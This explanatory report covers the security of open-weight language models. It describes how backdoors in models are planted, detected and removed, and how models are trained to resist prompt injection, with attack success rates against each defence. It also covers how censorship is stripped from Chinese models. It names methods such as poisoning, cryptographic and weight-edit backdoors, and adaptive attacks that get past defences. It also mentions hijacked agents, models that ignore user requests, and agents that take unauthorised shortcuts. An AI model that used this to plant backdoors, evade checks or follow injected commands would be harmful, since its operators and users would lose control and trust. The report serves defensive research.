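In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft, designed to recover the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no clean copy of the model, example of the trigger or further training. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them, and the researchers assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning.

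The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text. A poisoned model often reproduces fragments of its training examples. The scanner runs this prompt with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. These strings form a manageable list of possible triggers.

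It then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D]

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low in poisoned models, because they process the trigger almost separately. H is mainly the entropy of the next token, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. H falls towards zero when one continuation becomes nearly certain, as happens when the trigger always produces the same sentence. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and a low total is suspicious.

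Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. If the hidden behaviour is a fixed output, a real trigger will make the model give much the same answer to unrelated questions, so the scanner measures how similar the answers become. If the hidden behaviour is writing insecure code, the scanner checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers. Although the researchers assume no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, this last step needs a measure suited to that behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent leak passwords might need a different one.

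The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

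| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 detected (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 detected |
| No backdoor | 13 | No false alarms |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. Even a small rate would matter on a site the size of Hugging Face. Suppose someone scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, using a scanner that detects 88% of backdoored models and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones, and investigators would have to work out which alarms were real.

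In the five fixed-sentence cases that the scanner missed, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or it did not reach the final ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the scanner to have more trouble with triggers that depend on context, and with models trained to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The backdoors in their test models may also have been unusually easy to detect. About half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor contained the trigger, which probably encouraged memorisation. A model pretrained on billions of tokens that included 250 poisoned documents might reproduce those documents less readily. A backdoor made with Lazarus uses no poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise.

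Other researchers have worked on triggers defined by meaning. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the hidden behaviour, but they describe their results as preliminary and have stopped the project. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced strings, such as "deploy", that were close to the trigger of a public sleeper-agent model, but none of them set off the backdoor. Such strings would give an investigator a useful lead but not proof.

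Comparing a model with a trusted original is simpler. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. The Microsoft researchers say advanced AI agents can spot such edits, although reliable detection requires the original weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these agents. Western companies using Chinese models worry most that the original developer planted a backdoor. Comparison can't help in that case, because there is no clean version.

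### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Some backdoors are undetectable even in principle, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

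Call the honestly trained classifier h and the backdoored one h̃. Let D be any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. In practice, an inspector would do barely better than guessing.

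Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier can be given a backdoor that inspectors cannot feasibly detect if they only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The backdoored classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Someone who examined the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

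Their stronger theorem also applies to inspectors who have the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers classifiers built on random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights, both of which are simple models. For the Fourier classifiers, it assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve. For the networks, it assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random graph.

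Neither kind of model resembles a modern language model, whose developers train every layer. The stronger theorem therefore doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in Kimi K3. The signature method is easier to transfer, because a large network could contain a similar check. Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that Andis Draguns and colleagues planted a cryptographic backdoor in 2024 by setting weights directly.

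Kaneko also proved a limit on attackers who rely on poisoning. If a model can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Attackers therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

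The defender in this proof already has examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. Investigators might collect these after an attack, but a company checking a new download won't have them. The theorem also covers only poisoning in which the secret rule reaches the model through the labels, not attacks that edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. The backdoors that are hardest to find therefore probably require access to the model or its training run. Developers and anyone who uploads a derivative have that access, but a stranger who posts web pages does not.

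### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program P that should add two numbers modulo n (so that totals wrap around, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the total is still x + y. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to identify the faulty inputs. The same approach can defeat a backdoor because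 the attacker can't control the random inputs the model receives.

The method works only if the correct answers have a structure that lets someone reconstruct one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that they could remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to certain functions, including linear functions and polynomials. They also showed that no such method can work for every kind of data. Nobody knows how to break a request for a working web server into random questions whose answers combine into the right code, so the proofs don't yet offer a way to repair a language model.

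The available removal methods for language models lack such proofs and can damage the model. One defence tested against BadBone suppressed the backdoor but left the model too degraded to rely on. The 2022 paper also proved that signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. Latent adversarial training is worth trying when a company has reason to distrust a model, but a better test score afterwards wouldn't prove that the backdoor was gone.

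### What a clean inspection means

A clean scan means only that the scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. How reassuring this is depends on what the company suspected. A company might put the chance of a fixed-sentence backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests at 1%. If the scanner detects 88% of these and raises no false alarms, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.12%. The same result may hardly change the chance of a backdoor that Lazarus created or one that depends on context.

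In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison blames this uncertainty mainly on closed training data. He argues that without the data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it writes. Publishing the data would help investigators look for poisoned documents, but they would still have to find a few hundred among billions without knowing the trigger. The data also wouldn't reveal edits made directly to the weights.

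No one seems to have publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model contains a deliberate backdoor. The examples above came from researchers testing attacks or defences, and Microsoft had not observed attackers using Lazarus when it announced the technique. This is only slightly reassuring, because a competent attacker would avoid using the trigger until it was worth the risk of discovery.

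## Retraining a published model for security and controllability

A hidden behaviour is hard to train away when nobody knows what triggers it. Prompt injection is easier to work on, because a developer can make thousands of poisoned inputs, observe how the model responds and train it to respond differently. Much of the evidence on whether outsiders can make a published model more controllable therefore comes from work on prompt injection.

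### Controllability in testable terms

An operator is the person or company that deploys a model and decides what it is for. A model is controllable to the extent that it follows the operator's instructions over any instructions in the material it reads, stays within the scope the operator has authorised, and stops when told to. Testers can measure each separately. To test whose instructions the model follows, they can plant a command in an email and count how often the model carries it out. To test scope, they can list the systems an agent may use, leave open an easier route through another system, and count how often the agent takes it. To test whether it stops, they can send a stop order partway through a long task and count the actions that follow.

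A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, an agent that ignores every planted command might still use systems outside its scope. The training methods below mostly target planted commands, so good results from them are not evidence that a model will stay within its scope or stop when told. Monitoring by a host may catch some of the failures that training doesn't prevent.

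A controllable model can still be harmful, because it would obey an operator who wanted to attack someone. An operator may also want limits that users don't, such as the political restrictions in Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

### Training on pairs of good and hijacked responses

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a project by Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, adapted preference training, which developers already used to align models with human preferences. Each training example has one input and two possible responses, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. People usually have to judge which response is better, but for prompt injection a short program can build the pairs, because the response to the user's instruction is always better than the response to the planted one.

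The program starts with a public collection of instructions and their answers, and some instructions come with material to work on. In one of the team's examples, the instruction is to write a Python function for a task, and the task given in the material is to determine whether a number is prime. The program adds a second, randomly chosen instruction to the end of the material, in this case a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good response is the prime-number function, and the hijacked response is that dinosaurs are extinct, which the program copies from the collection's answer to the second instruction.

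Training then minimises the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

L = −log σ( β[log π(g|x) − log π₀(g|x)] − β[log π(h|x) − log π₀(h|x)] )

Here x is the poisoned input, g is the good response and h is the hijacked one. π(g|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of g, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. π₀ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the original model, so each square bracket measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the original. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns the difference m between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1.

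Suppose the original model gives the Python function a log-probability of −60 and the dinosaur answer −40, so the dinosaur answer is far more probable. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both brackets are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the function's log-probability to −50 and lowers the dinosaur answer's to −70, the brackets become 10 and −30. Then m is 1 + 3 = 4, σ(4) is about 0.98, and the loss falls to about 0.02. The function is now far more probable than the dinosaur answer, and this pair has little further effect on the weights.

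An earlier defence, StruQ, trained models only on the good responses. It was weaker than SecAlign because a language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and making one more probable does little to suppress any other in particular. In one model, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of hijacked responses to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300. With StruQ, the strongest computer-optimised attacks succeeded 27% of the time against a Mistral model and 45% against a Llama 3 model. With SecAlign, the rates were 1% and 8%.

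These defences depend on the software around the model to mark untrusted text. SecAlign does this with separators, and its successors add a message type for emails, web pages and other outside material. If an operator puts a stranger's email in the same message as the user's request, nothing marks the commands in the email as ones the model should ignore.

### The first version broke agents

SecAlign sharply reduced a larger model's performance on agent tasks, although it had seemed to cause almost no loss of capability in earlier tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), including some of the researchers behind SecAlign, reported the result in *Meta-SecAlign*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 tasks with simulated tools. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, completed 59.8% of the tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards.

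SecAlign always planted its commands at the end of the material, so models learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, which these models can then ignore. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

The team fixed this by putting about half of the planted commands at the beginning. They also had the original model write both responses in each pair, whereas SecAlign had taken them from a public dataset written by an older model. After this training, Llama 3.3 completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of 949 test cases, down from 14.7% for the original. Training on responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, worked less well. On another benchmark, SEP, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time against a model trained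 on GPT-5's responses and 4.0% against one trained on its own. The researchers think this is because a model trained on another model's answers also has to learn a new style, which interferes with learning to resist attacks.

Llama 3.3 rose above its original 59.8%, but the three other models the researchers tested on AgentDojo each lost between one and about two percentage points, so the rise isn't a general benefit of the method. The researchers couldn't fully explain it.

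The defence comes as an adapter, so an operator can adjust its strength without further training. Each adapted layer uses the weights W + (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter's rank. Setting α to 0 restores the original model. Raising it towards 8, the value used in training, steadily lowers the attack success rate with little effect on ordinary tasks.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most of these results came from attacks written in advance. Adaptive attacks search for wording that works on the model under test, and Meta-SecAlign offers little protection against the best of them. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacking model for each defence and gave it ten tries per example. It succeeded on 94.0% of examples against a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and Meta-SecAlign training, compared with 97.9% when the model had no defence.

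*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this weakness to the DPO loss, which measures progress from the original model's behaviour on the poisoned input. The original model is easy to hijack. In the worked example, the loss was almost zero once the log-probability of the dinosaur answer had fallen from −40 to −70, although a model not given the planted question would assign that answer a much lower probability.

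SecPO therefore replaces π₀(g|x) and π₀(h|x) with π₀(g|c) and π₀(h|c), where c is the input without the planted command. If the original model's log-probabilities given c are −45 for the function and −150 for the dinosaur answer, the brackets become −5 and 80. Then m is −0.5 − 8 = −8.5, and the loss is about 8.5 instead of 0.02, so training continues to lower the probability of the dinosaur answer. In a test on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, DPO reduced the average log-probability of hijacked responses to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

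The SecPO team also trained on stronger attacks. During training, one commercial model rewrote each planted command up to 240 times and another judged which version worked best. The researchers then reused the resulting attacks to train the 27-billion-weight Qwen model. They tested it on AgentDojo with an attacker that had 800 attempts at each case:

| Qwen model | Cases in which an attack succeeded |
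|---|---|
| No defence | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% |
| SecPO with stronger attacks in training | 8.8% |

The 8.8% rate represents seven successes in only 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The improvement is still far too large to be due to chance. The largest drop on any of nine capability benchmarks was 0.9 points.

Peng and colleagues addressed a different weakness. A hijacked agent often completes the user's task and the attacker's task in the same response, and a single label for the whole response can't show which part was wrong. In SecOPD, the model in training responds to a poisoned input, and the original model then scores each token of that response while looking at the clean input. For a token z, the training signal is

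A = log π₀(z|c) − log π(z|x)

with both probabilities also taking account of the tokens before z. Training discourages tokens with a negative score. The Python function would score close to zero, because the original model would have written much the same thing. A sentence about dinosaurs would start with a strongly negative score. This reduced the success rate of the trained attacker from 94.0% to 9.0%.

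Results from different papers in this area are hard to compare. *SecOPD* reports that SEP's prepared attacks succeed 28.9% of the time against the 27-billion-weight Qwen model with Meta-SecAlign training, while *Meta-SecAlign* reports 6.4% and *SecPO* reports 2.9%. The papers used different rules to decide when an attack had succeeded, which may explain some of the difference. They also share several authors, so they don't independently confirm one another.

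The main SecPO tests assume that the attacker can't use the model's weights, which is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private. But if a company publishes its repaired model, attackers can download it and practise in private without limit. The SecPO team also reports better resistance to attacks that use the weights, and argues that such attacks are easy to filter because they contain unreadable text. However, an attacker with a private copy could also make far more than 800 attempts with readable text.

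According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that defenders may only be able to make prompt injection less likely or less damaging. The SecPO results are consistent with this. An operator who used the model would still need to limit what a hijacked agent could do, for example by requiring a person to approve payments.

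### Companies' results on Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia's Nemotron models are easier to retrain than most open-weight models, because Nvidia publishes training data and recipes along with the weights. On 16 October 2026, the AI security company Alice announced the results of two projects to retrain Nemotron models, in a press release carried by Business News This Week.

The model developer AI21 trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to resist planted commands (indirect prompt injection), using reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces that Alice had built. Alice's *Train and Evaluate Safer, More Capable Agents* describes one of its simulations as a copy of an online seller's back office, with commands hidden across the interface. The training measured both whether the agent resisted the attack and whether it finished its legitimate task, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything.

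Alice says that this training increased the model's resistance by 41 points, to a level competitive with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The press release doesn't specify the test, the scores before and after, or the number of attempts. A gain of 41 points could mean that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45% to 4%, which would make the model useful for many jobs, or from 90% to 49%, which would leave it unsafe to trust with anything important.

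Alice has its own benchmark, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), although the release doesn't connect the 41 points to it. Each model attempts 147 office scenarios, three times apiece. A panel of eight AI models scores every attempt from 0 to 10 for security, and the tested model fails a scenario if any attempt scores below 7. In the latest round, Nemotron 3 Ultra failed 65% of scenarios and Kimi K3 failed 44%, so there was room for a large gain. The write-up gives Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate as 17% in the text but 24% in the results table, which is a reason for caution about all these figures.

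In the other project, Inflection AI retrained Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights, for its personal assistant Pi. Alice invented more than 20 users, some vulnerable and some manipulative, and used them in long test conversations. Inflection trained the model on the resulting data to make it less flattering and less likely to encourage unhealthy attachment. The companies report a 30% higher "alignment score" and an unnecessary refusal rate of 1.6%. They don't explain the score. They also don't give the earlier refusal rate, so it's unclear whether unnecessary refusals rose or fell.

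All of these figures come from companies that benefit from good results. Alice sells the training data and simulations, and Nvidia wants companies to build on Nemotron. The 41-point claim is plausible, since SecPO achieved a larger drop in successful attacks on a published benchmark, but outsiders would need the retrained weights and the test to check it. In July 2025, Nvidia reported much smaller gains of 6% in content safety and 7% in security from its own safety training recipe.

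### Side effects and the tests that would reveal them

Training against planted commands can make a model suspicious of any text that looks like a command. It might refuse to translate a recipe because the recipe says to beat two eggs. *Meta-SecAlign*, however, reports that retraining raised Llama 3.3's success rate at rewriting commands without carrying them out from 19.8% to 78.9%. Agents also need to act on what they read, as when a user asks for a payment to match an invoice. The SecPO team's Qwen model completed 71.7% of 60 tasks in which the material should affect the agent's next action, both before and after training.

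Retraining can also weaken a model's existing safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to answer harmful requests. SecAlign and its successors build their training pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Having the model write its own responses probably limits the damage. But the nine SecPO capability benchmarks, which cover tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics, don't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A customer's own fine-tuning could weaken the repair in the same way.

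Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training prompts said the insecure code was for teaching, so what the examples implied about the assistant seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

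Preference training steers a model away from the bad responses, which should make this outcome less likely. But SecAlign's empty answers also arose because the model applied a narrow lesson too broadly. Developers can't simply prevent such generalisation, because they rely on it. The SecPO training data contained no agent tasks, so the defence works in agents only because the model generalises what it learned.

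A developer therefore has to test much more than the fault it set out to fix. These regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that worked before, should cover at least the following:

| Test | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Known attacks, then new ones optimised against the retrained model | Resistance only to familiar attacks |
| Ordinary agent tasks, with a count of empty answers and endless loops | Lost capability |
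| Text containing commands that the user wants translated, summarised or acted on | Confusion between commands and material |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Over-refusal |
| Harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks | Weakened misuse safeguards |
| Tasks with an unauthorised shortcut, and stop orders partway through | Poor control in situations the training left out |
| Open questions on subjects unrelated to the training | Emergent misalignment |

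The developer should also run every test on the original model and repeat the tests in each configuration that customers will use. The SecPO team trained and tested its Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for customers who switch it on.

### What retraining costs

Memory is the main obstacle to retraining a very large model. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes for each weight. The weight itself takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment, takes another 2. A more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages that smooth the adjustments take 8. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the total is

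2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 terabytes

That would fill 560 accelerators (processors built for AI) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation. It is about 29 times the size of the K3 download, partly because Moonshot publishes the weights in compressed form. DPO also needs the frozen original model, which takes another 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. A team with a fixed set of training examples can avoid keeping that model in memory during training by calculating its probabilities once and storing them.

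Training an adapter takes much less memory because the original weights stay frozen and need no gradients or running averages. The adapters in the first SecAlign experiments contained less than 0.5% as many numbers as the models they changed. At 0.5%, an adapter for K3 would have 14 billion numbers and need 224 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. With the frozen weights at 2 bytes each, the total is about 5.8 terabytes, or 73 accelerators. If the team can train with the frozen weights in their compressed form, the total falls to about 1.8 terabytes, or 23 accelerators. The team also doesn't need a separate copy of the original model, because switching off the adapter restores it.

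| Job | Hardware | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for 8 billion weights (Meta-SecAlign) | 8 accelerators for up to half an hour | An individual researcher renting by the hour |
| Adapter for 70 billion weights (Meta-SecAlign) | 8 larger accelerators for 7 hours | A university group or small company |
| Adapter for 2.8 trillion weights, compressed | At least 23 accelerators | A host or well-funded start-up with specialist engineers |
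| Adapter for 2.8 trillion weights, uncompressed | At least 73 accelerators | A large host or technology company |
| Full fine-tuning of 2.8 trillion weights | At least 560 accelerators | A major AI developer, cloud company, government or alliance |

If renting an accelerator costs $3 an hour, training the adapter for the 70-billion-weight model would cost about $170, and a day on 560 accelerators would cost about $40,000. Many companies could afford that, but fewer could get hundreds of connected accelerators at short notice or employ people who know how to divide a model between them.

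Searching for strong attacks during training adds much more to the cost. The SecPO run on the 8-billion-weight Llama model took 18 hours on 16 accelerators, or 288 accelerator-hours, plus the fees for the two commercial models. If compute grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same search against K3 would take about 100,000 accelerator-hours, or $300,000. Reusing attacks found on a small model avoids most of this cost, and the SecPO team has released its attacks for others to train on. The largest model the team tried this on has about a hundredth as many weights as K3, so nobody yet knows whether reused attacks would work as well on K3.

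## Removing embedded political censorship

Anyone who wants to remove trained-in political refusals, omissions or slants from a model has to decide what a good answer would contain, and people disagree about that. Training against prompt injection is simpler in this respect, because the user's instruction always takes priority over the planted one, so developers know the right response in advance. Removing censorship is easier in that the repair does not have to withstand a user who is trying to undo it, since people who install an uncensored model want it to stay uncensored. It only has to survive accidental damage from compression or further fine-tuning.

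### Refusal, omission and official narrative

A model can censor by refusing to answer, by omitting important facts, or by presenting a government's version of events as fact. Refusals are easy to count because models use a few stock phrases for them. A tester has to know the subject to notice an omission or an official narrative.

*Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a China Media Project study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, divides slanted answers into hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda is a short, firm statement of the Chinese government's position in the language of its officials. Soft propaganda looks like any other chatbot answer, but it focuses on achievements and plays down criticism or treats it as bias. When the researchers asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure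 and described the government's response as swift.

Answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region, show the whole range. China has held large numbers of them in camps, which it describes as vocational training centres. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the American company CTGT asked about these camps. Colville and colleagues asked several models about human rights in Xinjiang more generally.

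| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, on Moonshot's website | Began an answer from international sources, then replaced it with a refusal |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, in English | Called the accusations an outright lie |
| A Japanese model that the company Abeja built on Qwen2.5 | Briefly listed the allegations, alongside the Chinese government's denials |
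| A model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Said the evidence shows that the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" |

A test that counted refusals would fail only the first of these models. DeepSeek V4 Flash would pass, but a user who knew nothing about Xinjiang would learn more from a refusal than from its answer, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing. Training a model to stop refusing could therefore make it more misleading.

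Refusals are also a small part of the problem in DeepSeek-R1. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 refused 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

Omissions are harder to measure. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can look for facts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. But the censored responses that Naseh and colleagues collected contained no reasoning, so this method doesn't work on them.

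Censorship also varies with the language of the question. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Qwen3 denied abuses in Xinjiang when Colville and colleagues asked in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when they asked in Thai and Hindi. A developer who tests a repair only in English could greatly overestimate or underestimate the censorship that remains in other languages.

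### Where the censorship comes from

Some slant comes from a model's training text. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a *Nature* study in which researchers took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had seen little or no Chinese state media and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy.

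The same researchers compared Western models' answers to political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% of the time for Claude Opus. These models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. Nobody has shown that Beijing planted this material for AI companies to collect, and state media may not explain the whole gap, because Chinese writers outside state media also censor themselves. The Llama experiment used concentrated propaganda, so it shows what such text can do to a model but not how much effect it has when mixed into trillions of other words.

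Developers can also add censorship in later training, and Chinese law gives them a strong reason to. According to Colville and colleagues, a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. The filing includes at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and the company's rules for vetting its training data. A standards committee under the regulator has published sample test questions that treat advocacy of democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

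Most of R1's censorship seems to have come from later training. Colville and colleagues found almost none in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained without first fine-tuning it on example answers, but a later release of R1 was among the most censored. Naseh and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, their 10,030 questions, and it censored 13%. That comparison is biased in V3's favor, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 censored. But R1 also censored many of 2,880 new questions about 96 sensitive subjects, including every question on 66 of those subjects.

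R1 also summarised and translated articles on these subjects, including 1,965 that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, without any sign of censorship. It could evidently process the forbidden material, but direct questions triggered the stock answers.

Censorship can also be applied outside the model's weights. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1 to comment on 646 sensitive topics, and the service sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include that filter.

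The source of the censorship affects how much a repair can do. If a developer taught a model to withhold facts it already knew, a modest amount of retraining may bring them out. If the model learned a slanted account, removing its refusals will only make it give that account more freely. Testers often can't tell which case they are dealing with. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a tool for finding the subjects a model refuses to discuss, and they say it can't distinguish a refusal the developer intended from one the model picked up by accident.

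### Perplexity, Microsoft and Multiverse

The American search company Perplexity released the first well-known repair, R1 1776, in February 2025. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions about these topics in several languages. It then ran the classifier on its users' questions, keeping only those from users who had given permission. This produced 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*. Perplexity paired them with factual answers and trained R1 on the pairs.

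eWeek gives an example of the change. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed how China might retaliate, for instance with export bans or cyberattacks. An investor would have had no use for the first answer, whatever their politics.

Perplexity ran its own tests of the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, also reports that the model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

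Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, followed in April 2025. The company trained R1 on about 350,000 examples in many languages, on subjects where people had reported bias, and on 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training set. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. That should have helped preserve R1's other abilities, since Meta-SecAlign worked better when a model learned from its own responses.

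Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. It reports that the model answers most of the questions that R1 blocked, and that its score for satisfying answers is 2.1 times R1's and 1.3 times R1 1776's. Microsoft chose the prompts and the scoring for this comparison with a competitor, and the ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

In July 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released versions of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which has 27 billion weights. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) says that its engineers found and removed the weights responsible for political restrictions, then put the models through a "healing process" to restore their accuracy. It doesn't explain how they identified those weights.

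Multiverse reports small changes in ability. GLM 5.1 dropped from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, and rose from 25.6 to 30.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. There is no obvious reason why removing political restrictions would improve a model's programming, so the gain may come from the healing process or from chance. The same could be true of the loss.

Multiverse measured censorship with its own benchmark, on which the repaired models' response rates moved towards those of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.1. If a response rate only records whether a model answered, a flat denial of the Xinjiang camps would improve it. Individual developers have also published repaired models, including Eric Hartford's ReAligned-Qwen3.5, which is based on an Alibaba model.

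### What outside tests of R1 1776 found

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's service to ask R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions, every one of which R1 had censored. They found no refusals or stock answers, so the repair worked extremely well at the narrow task of getting the model to respond.

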